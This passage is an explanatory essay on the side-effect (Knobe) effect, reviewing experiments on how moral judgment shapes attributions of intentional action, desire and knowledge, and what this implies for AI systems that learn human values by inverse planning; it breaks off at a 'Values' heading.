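# The side-effect effect: how moral judgment shapes what people call intentional, and what this means for machines that learn human values

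## What is an intentional side effect, and why would it matter for learning human values?

The side-effect effect, or Knobe effect, is a pattern in how people use the word "intentionally". The standard example is a short story about a company chairman. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new program will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The program starts and harms the environment, as the vice-president predicted. Did the chairman harm the environment intentionally?

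Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, paired this harm case with a help case, in which the program helps the environment and almost every other word stays the same. In both cases, the chairman foresees the effect but cares only about profit, so it is natural to expect the same answer about whether he affected the environment intentionally. The question matters to philosophers who want to know what an intentional action is. It also matters for inferring what people want from what they do, which some AI researchers now want machines to do.

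### Side effects, intentional action and intention

In this literature, a side effect is an outcome that an agent foresees but does not aim at, either as an end or as a means. Knobe, in *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations*, gives two requirements. The agent must know that her behavior will bring about the outcome, and she must not act for that purpose. The knowledge requirement rules out accidents, such as a driver skidding on ice into a fence. The purpose requirement rules out means. If the chairman had wanted to spoil a stretch of land so that he could buy it cheaply, the damage would have been a means and not a side effect. An outcome that meets both requirements can be good, bad or neutral.

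An intentional action is whatever people mean when they say someone did something "intentionally". The word applies to an action only under a description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson. A man flips a switch, which turns on the light, which alerts a burglar he knows nothing about. On Davidson's view, this is one action with three descriptions, and it is intentional under "flipping the switch" and "turning on the light" but not under "alerting the burglar". The chairman's action also has several descriptions: he started a program, raised profits and harmed the environment. The harm falls somewhere between turning on the light and alerting the burglar, because the chairman knew about it but was not trying to cause it.

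An intention is a state of mind distinct from a desire. Someone may want clean teeth and believe that only a dentist can clean them, but she won't go to the dentist until she intends to. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, argues that intentions are parts of plans, so they must be consistent with each other and with the person's beliefs in a way that desires need not be. For example, someone can reasonably want to play basketball and finish a paper today while knowing there isn't time for both, but she can't reasonably intend to do both, because she doesn't believe she could carry out a plan that includes them.

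### Can someone do a thing intentionally without intending it?

The obvious view is that doing something intentionally requires intending to do it, which Bratman calls the Simple View. On this view, the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally, because he did not intend to harm it, and the same is true of every side effect. Alfred Mele, a philosopher of action, reached the same conclusion about side effects in a 2001 analysis. According to Knobe, Mele gave up that conclusion after seeing a draft of Knobe's paper. Hindriks, in *Normativity in Action*, says instead that Mele gave up the suggestion that people assume blame requires intentional action.

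Bratman had attacked the Simple View long before with a case about video games. An ambidextrous player plays two games at once, one with each hand, and tries in each to guide a missile into a target. Both games are hard, and there is a reward for hitting either target, so he sensibly tries for both. He knows that he cannot hit both, because the machines are linked and will shut down if he is about to do so. Suppose that he hits target 1, by skill and in the way he was trying to. He surely hit it intentionally, so on the Simple View he must have intended to hit it. Since he was trying for target 2 in exactly the same way, he must have intended to hit that as well. But it would be irrational to intend to hit each target while knowing that he could not hit both, and he did nothing irrational. Bratman concludes that the player hit target 1 intentionally without, strictly speaking, intending to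 hit it. The player intended something weaker, perhaps to hit the target if he could.

The player was at least trying to hit the target, so Bratman uses another example for side effects. A runner intends to run a marathon and believes that it will wear down his sneakers, but he does not intend to wear them down. He plans how to reach the track by nine o'clock, but not how to wear down his sneakers, and he does not check the soles as he runs to see whether they are wearing down. Yet Bratman thinks that the runner may well wear them down intentionally, most clearly if he notices it happening and the sneakers matter to him, as a family heirloom would.

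Bratman thinks the word "intentional" applies this broadly because people sort actions into intentional and unintentional partly to hold one another responsible. He quotes the nineteenth-century moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held that people cannot escape responsibility for the foreseen bad consequences of their acts by pleading that they did not desire them. Bratman wants this concern with responsibility to affect what counts as done intentionally but not what counts as intended, because the role of intentions is to explain what people go on to think and do. He does not say exactly which side effects count as intentional, though he wonders in passing whether the agent must be aware of bringing about the effect and "not indifferent" to it. The second requirement fits the chairman's case poorly, since indifference is the only attitude he expresses toward the environment.

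In the sneakers case, the runner's own attitude to the heirloom makes the difference. Knobe takes a more unsettling suggestion from *Practical Reasoning*, a 1976 article by the philosopher Gilbert Harman, that whether people judge a side effect intentional can depend on their own attitude toward it. If so, two observers could agree completely about the chairman's state of mind and still disagree about whether he acted intentionally, because one cares about the environment and the other doesn't.

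### What ordinary speakers seemed to require

One way forward was to find out how people use the word "intentional". Knobe grants that ordinary language doesn't settle the question, since people might call side effects intentional and be wrong, but he thinks it offers some guidance in hard cases. Cova gives ordinary language more weight in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, arguing that the notion of intentional action is older than the philosophy of action and belongs to everyday understanding. A theory that strays too far from common use therefore risks, on this view, being a theory of a different concept.

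The psychologist Bertram Malle and Knobe had published the main evidence in 1997. Their participants agreed closely about how intentional various behaviors were, whether or not the instructions defined the word. When asked what it means to do something intentionally, people named desire, belief, intention and awareness. When judging particular cases, they also required skill. Chandrashekar's *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality* reports two preregistered replications of the rating study, with 46 and 817 participants, which again found high agreement and no sign that a definition mattered.

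All five ingredients are facts about the agent, and none concerns whether the outcome was good. This fitted the philosophy of the time. As Waleszczynski, Obidzinski and Rejewska describe them, standard accounts made intentionality depend on clearly definable descriptive properties of the agent or the situation. Malle and Knobe also concluded that people regard an effect as intentional only if the agent was specifically trying to bring it about. The replications do not bear on that conclusion, since high agreement about ordinary behaviors is little evidence of how people judge the unusual case of an effect that the agent foresaw but was not trying to cause.

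Knobe later called the conclusion "too hasty", because most people who read the harm case said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while most who read the help case denied that he helped it intentionally. Knobe then put the harm case to new readers in a Manhattan park, asking some whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and others whether it was his intention to harm it. In the first group, 87% said yes, compared with only 29% in the second. Bratman had already argued that the two notions are distinct, and these readers distinguished them without being prompted. In *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action*, Knobe and Burra (2006) describe people as applying "intention" according to what they believe about the agent's psychological states, and "intentionally" at least partly according to whether they think the behavior is morally good or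 bad.

### Inferring what people want

Judging whether an action was intentional is part of what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, goals and intentions to others. Malle and Knobe (2001) describe it as a conceptual framework that helps people perceive, explain, predict and change behavior by reference to mental states. The part that matters most here is goal attribution, which means inferring from someone's actions and situation what she was trying to achieve.

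AI researchers are interested in goal attribution because of value learning, in which an AI system infers what people value instead of having it written in by hand. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, describes the main approach, inverse reinforcement learning. The system observes a person's behavior, assumes that she acts effectively to get what she wants, and looks for a reward function, a numerical statement of how much she wants each outcome, that would explain the behavior. But many different sets of wants could lead to the same behavior. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a store shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think that the can contains it.

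Bayesian models of theory of mind, which de Font-Reaulx credits to Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, make headway by bringing in what the observer already knows. The version for goals goes by the name of inverse planning: assume that people plan more or less rationally, and reason back from their actions to their goals. In symbols,

P(goal | actions, situation) ∝ P(actions | goal, situation) × P(goal)

The observer wants to find the left-hand side, which is the probability of a goal given what the person did and the circumstances. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer calculates the right-hand side for every candidate goal and then scales the results so that they add up to one.

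P(actions | goal, situation) is the probability that someone with that goal would act this way in this situation. A shopper who wants anchovies will very likely take the anchovy can. A shopper who wants tuna will seldom take it if the labels are clear, but will do so fairly often if the two cans look alike and stand side by side. To estimate this probability, we assume that people plan rationally but sometimes make mistakes. How much error to allow for is a hard question, and it may not be possible to answer it from behavior alone.

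P(goal) is the probability of the goal before anyone saw the action. If Ben's friends know that he hates anchovies, P(goal) is low for anchovies and high for tuna.

An example with invented numbers shows how these factors can offset each other. Suppose Ben's friends think there is a 0.9 chance that he wants tuna and a 0.1 chance that he wants anchovies. When the labels are clear, someone who wants tuna takes the anchovy can one time in ten, and someone who wants anchovies takes it nine times in ten. Multiplying each chance by the matching rate gives 0.09 in both cases, so after seeing Ben take the anchovies, his friends should think he was equally likely to have wanted either. When the cans look alike, someone who wants tuna takes the anchovy can four times in ten, and someone who wants anchovies takes it six times in ten. The products are then 0.36 and 0.06, so after the same action the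 probability that Ben wanted tuna is about 86%.

Side effects are a common hazard for this kind of inference. Another of de Font-Reaulx's characters, Miriam, gets a flu shot because she values not having the flu. Suppose she also knows that her arm will ache. An observer who took every foreseen result for a goal would conclude that Miriam wanted an aching arm. Inverse planning assigns that goal a low probability, since few people want an aching arm and anyone who did would have easier ways to get one. P(goal) is how likely people are to have a goal, and no term in the formula represents whether the goal is good.

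### Describing first, evaluating second

This suggests splitting value learning into two stages. A system would first describe what people want as accurately as it can, without judging whether they are right to want it. Only then would it, or the people in charge of it, ask which of those wants to promote. De Font-Reaulx's paper fits this picture well, though it does not explicitly set out the two stages. He treats values as psychological facts, each an outcome paired with a number for how much the person values it, and leaves a question about which wants to promote until the end. Suppose someone values smoking only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health. Should an AI help him smoke, or serve the wants he would have if he knew better? Whatever the answer, it is still accurate to say that he wants to smoke, given what he believes. Much of the appeal of a neutral first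 stage is that people who disagree about what the AI should do can still agree on this description.

People may not be neutral when they attribute goals to others. A system could learn from people's reports of what others wanted or did intentionally, or its designers could model its way of interpreting behavior on the human one. If people attribute goals and intentions partly by judging whether the outcome was good or bad, then moral judgment already enters at the first stage, and the system will pass on partly moral judgments as if they were plain records of what people want.

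## What did the experiments find, and who shows the effect?

Moral judgment is a general problem for goal attribution only if the asymmetry holds across many kinds of people and stories. Knobe's first evidence came from two stories and 120 people in a Manhattan park.

### Knobe's two experiments

Knobe gave the chairman story to 78 people. Each person read one randomly chosen version, rated from 0 to 6 how much blame (or praise) the chairman deserved, and said whether he had harmed (or helped) the environment intentionally. In the harm case, 82% said he harmed it intentionally, while in the help case, 77% said he did not help it intentionally.

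That leaves 23% who thought he helped intentionally. In a 2010 review article, *Person as Scientist, Person as Moralist*, Knobe gives this figure as 33%, but 23% seems to be right. If half the 78 people read each case, 32 of 39 called the harm intentional and 9 of 39 called the help intentional. Those counts give a chi-square statistic of 27.2, the value Knobe published in 2003. A figure of 33% would give about 19.

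People might have special beliefs about companies and pollution, so Knobe wrote another story with the same structure. A lieutenant orders a squad to the top of Thompson Hill. In the harm case, a sergeant warns that the move will put the men in the enemy's line of fire and that some will surely die. In the help case, he says the move will take them out of the line of fire and save them. In both cases, the lieutenant answers that he doesn't care what happens to the soldiers and only wants to take the hill. Each of the 42 participants read one version. In the harm case, 77% said he intentionally put the soldiers in the line of fire, and in the help case, 70% said he did not intentionally take them out of it.

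Knobe then combined the ratings of blame and praise from the two experiments. On average, people gave the agent 4.8 out of 6 for blame in the harm cases and only 1.4 for praise in the help cases. People who gave more blame or praise were also more likely to call the side effect intentional, with a correlation of .53. Knobe suggested that the asymmetry in blame and praise might explain the asymmetry in judgments of intentional action.

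The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because Knobe calculated it across all 120 people, whichever case they read. The harm cases drew both higher ratings and more "yes" answers, so the two measures would correlate even if, among people who read the same case, those who blamed the agent more were no more likely to say that he acted intentionally.

### Larger samples

In *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated 28 published psychology experiments with samples from many places. For the chairman story, 7,982 participants rated how intentionally the chairman acted on a 7-point scale instead of answering yes or no. The average was 5.34 in the harm case and 2.17 in the help case. The difference was 1.75 standard deviations, compared with 1.45 in Knobe's experiment. It was statistically significant in 95% of the samples, and no sample showed a significant difference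 in the opposite direction.

This is an unusually good result for a replication. Only about half of the 28 effects replicated, and three quarters were smaller than in the original studies. The side-effect effect was larger than in the original study and was one of the largest of the 28. A separate project on the reproducibility of experimental philosophy, led by Cova, also replicated Knobe's experiment.

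Most studies of the chairman story used people who were easy to recruit, such as students or people in a park. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, gave a slightly shortened German version to a random sample of people in private households in Germany, as part of a long-running national survey. They analyzed the answers of 2,295 people, about half of whom read each case. In the harm case, 90.5% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while in the help case only 7.5% said that he helped it intentionally. Of the earlier chairman studies they compared with their own, none had a higher figure for harm and only one had a lower figure for help.

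Each German respondent read only one case, but we can still work out the minimum share of people who would give the asymmetric pair of answers. If 90.5% of people would say "yes" to the harm case and 92.5% would say "no" to the help case, then at least 83% would do both, assuming that reading one case does not change how they answer the other.

The German data also show that blame and praise go with judgments of intentionality even among people who read the same story, which Knobe's correlation could not show. Among people who read the harm case, those who called the harm intentional gave an average of 5.3 for blame on a scale from 1 to 6, and those who did not gave 3.7. Among people who read the help case, the averages for praise were 3.9 and 2.3. But people who thought the harm unintentional blamed the chairman almost as much as people who thought the help intentional praised him, so people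 evidently don't need to think a harm was intentional to blame someone for it.

### Other stories

Nearly everyone in these large samples read about the same chairman, but the psychologist Fiery Cushman and Alfred Mele used 16 stories in *Intentional Action: Two-and-a-Half Folk Concepts?* (2008). People's answers to a story depended partly on which stories they had read before it, which is called an order effect, but the asymmetry between good and bad side effects remained. Order effects are still a reason for caution about any experiment in which one person judges many stories, since she may judge the later ones by comparing them with the earlier ones. Researchers can avoid this by giving each person a single story or by counting only her first answer.

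People do not always call a foreseen bad side effect intentional. Cova describes a story by Mele and Cushman in which a woman fills in an empty pond next to her lot to prevent a mosquito infestation. She knows that this will sadden the children who play there, and she deeply regrets it. Most people said that she did not make the children sad intentionally. The asymmetry can also appear when hardly anything moral is at stake. In another story Cova discusses, a company's new program raises profits but lowers sales in New Jersey, and the chairperson doesn't care about New Jersey. Most people said that she intentionally decreased sales there, but when the program increased sales in New Jersey, most denied that she did so intentionally.

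*Many Labs 2* also included an experiment meant to detect moral disapproval from judgments of intentionality. Participants read about a director who knew his video would encourage either gay men or couples in general to French kiss in public. In the original study of 44 people, by Inbar and colleagues, participants rated the encouragement as more intentional when it concerned gay men, with an average of 4.36 on a 7-point scale, against 2.91 for couples in general. In the replication, with 7,117 people, the averages were 3.48 for gay men and 3.51 for couples in general. This is weak evidence against the side-effect effect, because many participants may have seen nothing wrong with either kind of kissing. But it does suggest that researchers can't safely infer what people disapprove of from what they call intentional.

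Researchers have also looked for similar asymmetries in outcomes that are not side effects. Malle and Knobe found that people require skill before they call an action intentional, and Cova reports that this requirement loosens when the action is bad. In one story, Jake wants to win a rifle contest. When he hits the bull's-eye by expert marksmanship, 79% of people say that he hit it intentionally, but only 28% do when his hand slips and the wild shot happens to hit. In another story, Jake shoots his aunt to inherit her money. When he shoots expertly, 95% say that he killed her intentionally, and 76% do when his hand slips and the shot goes wild. A lack of skill therefore lowers the figure by 51 percentage points for the bull's-eye and by 19 for the murder. Morality is not the only difference between the stories, however, since a bad shot is much more likely to kill a person than to hit a bull's-eye.

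### Why most Germans in one experiment said "no"

In *Evidence for the Context Dependence of the Side-Effect Effect*, Lau and Reisenzein (2016) presented the most detailed challenge to the generality of the effect. They ran four experiments with 565 German speakers, almost all students. They had planned to replicate the effect in German and then find out what influences it, but most participants in the first experiment did not call the bad side effect intentional.

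That experiment had 320 participants and replaced the chairman story with two others. In one, a minister of education approves a program that will improve teaching and research but leave many applicants without a university place. In the other, a wartime sniper has to kill an enemy officer to cover his comrades' retreat, and he knows that the muzzle flash will reveal his position. Only 30% said that the minister intentionally deprived applicants of places, and 33% said that the sniper intentionally revealed himself.

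Lau and Reisenzein also varied two details within each story. The agent regretted the side effect, welcomed it, said he didn't care about it, or expressed no attitude. The ending either mentioned only the side effect, as Knobe's did, or also confirmed that the agent had achieved his goal. Neither change reliably affected the yes-or-no answers. Even when the minister said he didn't care and the ending matched Knobe's, only 37.5% of participants called the side effect intentional, so differences in the agent's attitude or the ending don't explain the low figures.

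In their second experiment, Lau and Reisenzein translated the chairman story and gave it to 123 students. This time 76% said that he harmed the environment intentionally. The minister and the sniper both had good aims, and Lau and Reisenzein wondered whether this had made participants less likely to call the side effects intentional. So they gave some participants a chairman who wanted to make the company's products cheaper and more durable, instead of one who wanted profit. Slightly more people said that this chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but the difference was too small to be reliable.

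In the third experiment, 45 students judged nine stories, including six more from earlier research. The chairman's side effect was the only one that a majority (58%) called intentional. Each student also read a version of every story in which the agent wanted the bad effect or used it as a means to his goal. Across the nine stories, 81% of answers called the effect intentional in that version, compared with 32% when it was only a side effect, so the agent's aim strongly influenced these students' judgments.

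This design could have lowered all the figures for side effects, including the chairman's. A participant who has read about a minister who wants fewer students may find a minister who merely foresees fewer students innocent by comparison. That can't explain the results of the first experiment, in which nobody read both versions of a story.

The fourth experiment included a new story that resembled the chairman's. The head of a drug company raises the price of a drug to increase profits, knowing that some people will no longer be able to afford it and not caring. As Lau and Reisenzein had predicted, a majority (59%) said he brought this about intentionally. The table compares the figures for bad side effects with any that Lau and Reisenzein give from earlier studies.

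| Story | Called intentional in the earlier study | Called intentional in Lau and Reisenzein |
|---|---|---|
| Chairman | 82% | 76%, 58% and 71% in three experiments |
| Drug company | New story | 59% |
| Terrorist | 92% | 47% and 49% in two experiments |
| Smoothie (lemonade in German) | 95% | 44% |
| Sniper | 55% | 33% |
| Minister of education | New story | 30% |
| City planner | Different wording | 18% |

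How damaging these results are depends on what counts as the effect. Lau and Reisenzein counted it as present only if more than half of the participants called the bad side effect intentional. They thought a weaker standard would make the effect a "minority phenomenon" and much less interesting. But Knobe's puzzle is about the difference between good and bad side effects, and the first three experiments had no good side effects to compare. The fourth experiment added good side effects to the chairman, terrorist and drug company stories, and only 8% to 10% of participants called them intentional. In all three stories, a much larger share called the bad side effect intentional, though in the terrorist story that share fell just short of a majority.

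We don't know how many people would have called a good side effect intentional in the minister or sniper stories. Lau and Reisenzein assumed the figure would be 10% there too, and on that assumption six of the nine stories in the third experiment showed no reliable difference between good and bad side effects. With only 45 participants, though, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

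The German language probably does not explain the low figures. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues asked about the chairman using the same German word, *absichtlich*, and over 90% said "yes" in the harm case. Lau and Reisenzein suspect that stereotypes about social roles explain the difference. People may already believe that executives are careless about the harm they do and that ministers or soldiers act under obligations, and they may rely on those beliefs even when the story gives them other information. This would explain why people judged the head of a drug company as they judged the chairman, but judged the minister differently. But the stories also differ in other ways, such as who suffers the harm (in the sniper's case, chiefly the sniper), and the experiments do not separate the effects of these differences.

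Lau and Reisenzein also did not fully reproduce a related finding about means. Cova and Naar had found that people called a morally bad means intentional 82% of the time and a good one only 42% of the time. The low figure for good means is odd, because people choose their means deliberately. In one of the German stories, a farmer increases his income either by growing genetically modified corn (the bad means) or by growing an old breed of potato at risk of extinction (the good means). Across six such stories, 87% of the answers called the good means intentional, and only two stories showed a reliable difference between good and bad means.

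### Languages and cultures

Knobe and Burra also tested the effect in Hindi in their study comparing "intention" with "intentionally". Their 61 participants, Hindi-speaking students in South Asian clubs at Princeton and Yale, showed the usual asymmetry. However, students at American universities provide limited evidence about people in India. Clark and colleagues later compared Americans with Indians tested in either Hindi or English, and the Indians tended to judge the helpful side effects as more intentional than the harmful ones.

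Robbins, Shepard and Rochat (2017) made the broadest comparison, in *Variations in judgments of intentional action and moral evaluation across eight cultures*. They rewrote the chairman story so that a leader approves a farming policy that will increase the community's profits and also either harm or improve the local environment. The leader was a chief executive for some groups and a village high chief for others, depending on local custom. The main experiment had 348 participants in nine groups. Some groups were very small, and all were convenience samples.

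| Group | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 60 | Usual asymmetry |
| Atlanta students | 25 | Usual asymmetry |
| South Korea (Seoul) | 34 | Usual asymmetry |
| Mexican coffee workers | 16 | Usual asymmetry |
| Guatemalan migrant workers in Mexico | 17 | Usual direction, weak evidence |
| Honduras | 35 | Usual direction, weak evidence |
| Costa Rica (Bribri village) | 21 | Usual direction, weak evidence |
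| Samoa | 73 | Reversed |
| Vanuatu | 67 | Reversed, weak evidence |

All 16 of the Mexican coffee workers said that the leader harmed the environment intentionally, and none said that he helped it intentionally. In Samoa and Vanuatu, people called the help intentional more often than the harm.

Participants in Samoa and Vanuatu read both versions, so Robbins and colleagues could check whether the effect also reversed within individuals. About half of the participants in Samoa and 42% in Vanuatu gave different answers to the two versions. Of these, 73% in Samoa and 64% in Vanuatu said the chief helped intentionally but did not harm intentionally. Robbins and colleagues describe both majorities as statistically significant, but the one in Vanuatu was about 18 people to 10. Tossing a coin 28 times would give a split at least that uneven almost one time in five, so the evidence for a reversal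 is much stronger in Samoa than in Vanuatu.

Follow-up experiments suggested that the reversal depends on the agent's status. Robbins and colleagues gave some of the same people in Samoa and Vanuatu stories about a commoner. When the side effect was good, 92% of the Samoans and 89% of the people in Vanuatu said a chief brought it about intentionally, compared with 42% and 56% for a commoner. When the side effect was bad, the agent's status made no difference to whether people called it intentional.

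Calling the character a "high chief" does not by itself reverse the effect. When 56 American students read about a high chief, 82% called the harm intentional and 14% called the help intentional, about the same as for an executive. But status did matter in the United States. When another 60 students read about a co-worker with no special power, only 53% said the co-worker harmed the environment intentionally, compared with 92% in the Atlanta group that read about an executive. Only 12 students in the Atlanta group read the harm case, however.

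Robbins and colleagues think that differences in what blame means may explain the reversal. In Samoa and Vanuatu, chiefs largely decide who deserves punishment, and blaming a chief is a more serious matter than blaming an executive is in New York. The correlations fit this idea. Within the American groups, people who called the harm intentional also gave more blame, but intentionality was not reliably linked to praise. In Samoa and Vanuatu, only the link with praise was reliable. However, the Costa Rican villagers also live under a chief, and they leaned in the usual direction.

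Robbins and colleagues also raise the possibility that people in these societies see a chief's power differently. Suppose a Samoan reader assumes that a chief looks after the land. She may not believe this chief when he says he doesn't care, and may conclude that he wanted to help. In that case, she and a New Yorker would disagree about what the leader wanted, and her answer would not show that morality affects the use of "intentionally" differently in Samoa.

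An Iranian study, *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب* (roughly, "Assessing the Replicability of the Knobe Effect"), also found contrary evidence. It tested eight harm stories and eight help stories on 416 university students and did not find the usual asymmetry in any of them. Only 26 students read each story, so the study could easily have missed small differences, but it would almost certainly have detected a gap as wide as the one in Knobe's chairman experiment.

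### Differences between individuals

In the 2006 paper that named the side-effect effect, Leslie, Knobe and Cohen found the asymmetry in children as young as four. Other researchers have found it in patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex and, for at least some stories, in autistic adults.

Legal training does not seem to remove the effect. In *Mens Rea Ascription, Expertise and Outcome Effects* (2017), Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde surveyed professional judges and found that they were more likely to call a side effect intentional when its outcome was worse. In principle, how badly things turned out should not affect judgments of mens rea, the guilty state of mind that the criminal law requires for most serious offenses.

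Even within a single population, some people don't show the effect. The 56 American students who read about a high chief judged both the harm and the help versions. Of these, 38, or about two thirds, called the harm intentional and the help unintentional. Another 16 gave the same answer to both versions, and the remaining two called the help intentional and the harm unintentional.

The German survey is large enough to look for traits that go with these differences. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues estimated how much each trait changed the gap between the harm and help cases while holding the others fixed:

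- **Immigration.** The gap was 20 percentage points smaller for first-generation immigrants than for people without a migration background. The children of immigrants did not differ reliably from the latter.
- **Children at home.** The gap was 13 points smaller for people with children under nine.
- **Occupation.** The gap was 11 points larger for managers.
- **Religion.** The gap was 7 points smaller for people who belonged to a religious community.
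- **Gender.** The gap was about 5 points larger for women, though the evidence for this was weak.

Personality, as measured by the Big Five traits, made no detectable difference, although earlier work by Feltz and Cokely had linked the effect to extraversion.

These comparisons were exploratory. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Immigration, children and managerial work remained when they kept only the strongest predictors, but religion and gender dropped out. The difference by religion does fit a finding by Clark and colleagues that religious belief weakens the effect.

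The researchers suggest that the difference for immigrants might come from different moral norms or from their command of German, and that managers may be better at taking the chairman's point of view. The explanation for managers is hard to accept, because the chairman says in both cases that he doesn't care about the environment. Taking his point of view should therefore make the two cases seem more alike, but managers found them less alike.

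All these differences are small next to the effect itself. Once the researchers knew which story a person had read, adding all her personal characteristics barely improved their predictions of her answer. Their model predicted the weakest effect for religious first-generation immigrant men with young children, but even in this group it predicted that 71% would call the harm intentional and 43% the help. For non-religious women managers without a migration background, the group with the strongest predicted effect, the figures are 97% and 1%.

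Schmidt-Petri and colleagues conclude from this variation that the effect almost certainly has no single true explanation, but their data do not establish that. Everyone might judge intentionality by the same process and still give different answers, because people differ in what they consider bad or in what they expect of a company chairman.

### How general is the effect?

Researchers have sampled people much more thoroughly than stories. The chairman result is about as dependable as any in psychology, at least in the United States and Germany, but we can't use it to predict precisely how people will judge ministers, snipers or co-workers. For agents in general, the evidence supports a weaker claim, that people in most of the places studied call a bad side effect intentional more often than a good one. For some stories, only a minority call even the bad one intentional. Results from Samoa,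 India and Iran make it unlikely that even the weaker claim is true everywhere. The size of the asymmetry, and sometimes its direction, depends on who the agent is and what people expect of someone in that position.

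## Does moral judgment also change what people say others want, know and value?

If moral judgment affected only what people call intentional, the designers of a system that learns human values could leave out that concept and lose little. The system would still need some way of telling what people want, know and value.

Some researchers explained the side-effect effect by peculiarities of the concept of intentional action, while others thought it came from something general in how people attribute mental states. In *The Pervasive Impact of Moral Judgment*, Pettit and Knobe (2009) tested whether the effect extends beyond intentional action by keeping the usual kind of story but asking about other attitudes.

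### Deciding, favoring and intending

In their first experiment, 37 students read either the harm or the help case of the chairman story. They rated, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree), the statement that the chairman decided to harm (or help) the environment. The average rating was 4.6 in the harm case and 2.7 in the help case.

The second experiment had 62 participants and a milder story. An assistant manager at a coffee chain argues forcefully for a new way of preparing and serving coffee. The assistant manager knows it will mean more work for the employees and make them very unhappy, but says that profits should be the goal. In the help case, the new procedure means less work. Some students rated whether the assistant manager "advocated" making the employees do more (or less) work, and others whether the assistant manager was "in favor of" it.

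People might simply agree more readily with any statement about a bad outcome, so Pettit and Knobe also asked about a negative attitude, opposition. In this story, a chief executive rejects a policy because it would reduce profits, and doesn't care that it would also harm (or help) the environment. The 56 participants agreed less that the executive was opposed to harming the environment than to helping it. We would expect this if people see an indifferent agent as more favorable toward a bad outcome than toward a good one.

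The table gives the average ratings. The figures for desire come from Tannenbaum, Ditto and Pizarro's experiment on the chairman story, which Pettit and Knobe describe.

| Statement about the agent | Help case | Harm case |
|---|---|---|
| Had a desire to bring about the effect | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Decided to bring it about | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| Advocated bringing it about | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Was in favor of bringing it about | 2.6 | 3.8 |
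| Was opposed to bringing it about | 3.4 | 2.3 |

For the four positive attitudes, people clearly rejected the statements about help, but their ratings of the statements about harm were close to 4, the midpoint of the scale. They were less willing to deny that the agent favored the harm, but they did not confidently say that it did. An average near 4 could come from people who were unsure or from people who disagreed with one another. The gaps between help and harm range from 1.2 to 1.9 points, which is smaller than the 3.2-point gap for "intentionally" in *Many Labs 2*, which also used a 7-point scale.

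Pettit and Knobe's samples were small, and their results only narrowly reached statistical significance. If it made no difference whether the outcome was morally good or bad, chance would produce gaps at least as large as theirs about 2%, 4% and 5% of the time in the three experiments.

Most people agree with Bratman that the chairman did not intend to harm the environment, but whether a side effect is morally good or bad still has some influence on whether people say it was intended. In Knobe's study, 29% of readers said that it was the chairman's intention to harm the environment, and nobody said that it was his intention to help it. When McCann asked about the harm case in three ways, 64% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, 42% that he intended to harm it, and 27% that it was his intention to harm it. In all 21 of Cushman's pairs of stories about side effects,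 people agreed more strongly that the agent intended the effect when it was bad than when it was good.

Pettit and Knobe suspect that every concept everyday psychology uses to describe an agent's attitudes depends at least partly on morality. That is a very broad conclusion to draw from a few words. They grant that morality makes little difference at the extremes. If someone wants an outcome and carries out a plan to achieve it, nearly everyone says she brought it about intentionally, whether it was good or bad. Nearly everyone also agrees that she didn't if she caused it by a muscle spasm. Morality influences people's answers when the agent's attitude lies between these extremes, as it does with side effects.

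### Means and ends

The phrases people use to connect an agent's actions give some idea of how they understand the agent's plan. For example, we can say that the chairman started the program "in order to" increase profits, or that he increased profits "by" starting the program. In both sentences, starting the program is the means and increasing profits is the end. In *Person as Scientist, Person as Moralist*, Knobe uses these phrases to find out which actions people regard as means to which others.

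The chairman starts the program to increase profits. The program also affects the environment, but nothing in the story indicates that this effect helps produce the profit. It should therefore sound equally wrong to say that he harmed the environment in order to increase profits or that he helped it in order to increase profits. But on a scale from 1 to 7, people gave the statement about harm an average of 4.6 and the statement about help only 3.0. The results were similar for statements that he increased profits "by harming" the environment (4.4) or "by helping" it (3.0).

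Knobe suggests that people see the structure of the plan differently in the two cases. In the help case, they think of the program as having two separate results, profit and a better environment. In the harm case, they think of starting the program and harming the environment as a single step toward profit. If he is right, people in the harm case see the harm as part of the means, not as a side effect.

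This would matter more than a change in how people use one verb, because we expect people to treat their means and side effects differently. Bratman's marathon runner wears down his sneakers as a side effect of running. If they held up, he would do nothing about it, but if he needed them worn out for some purpose, he would find another way to wear them down. An observer who mistakes a side effect for a means will therefore wrongly predict what the agent will do next.

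The ratings don't establish that people make this mistake. Companies often save money by polluting, so some readers may have assumed that the harm made the program profitable. Few would assume that the help did. English speakers also use "in order to" when they mention a downside of doing something. We can say that a woman missed her sister's wedding in order to finish a report, although missing the wedding did not get the report written. A better test would be to ask what the chairman would do if the program turned out just as profitable but harmless. Someone who thought of the harm as a means should expect him to have a problem.

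### Knowledge

James Beebe and Wesley Buckwalter asked people whether the chairman knew that the program would harm (or help) the environment. People were more willing to say that he knew about the harm than about the help, even though the two cases are supposed to match in what he knows. This is called the epistemic side-effect effect.

Knobe's explanation is that knowing something requires enough evidence to rule out the relevant alternatives, and that moral judgment influences which alternatives seem relevant. In this brief form, the explanation doesn't cover why the alternatives to harm should be easier to rule out than the alternatives to help.

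The finding makes the original experiment harder to interpret. If readers think the chairman was more certain of the harm than of the help, the two cases differ for them in his state of mind as well as in whether the outcome was good or bad. Judgments about what someone knows also affect judgments about what he wants, as in the case of Ben and his can of anchovies.

### Values

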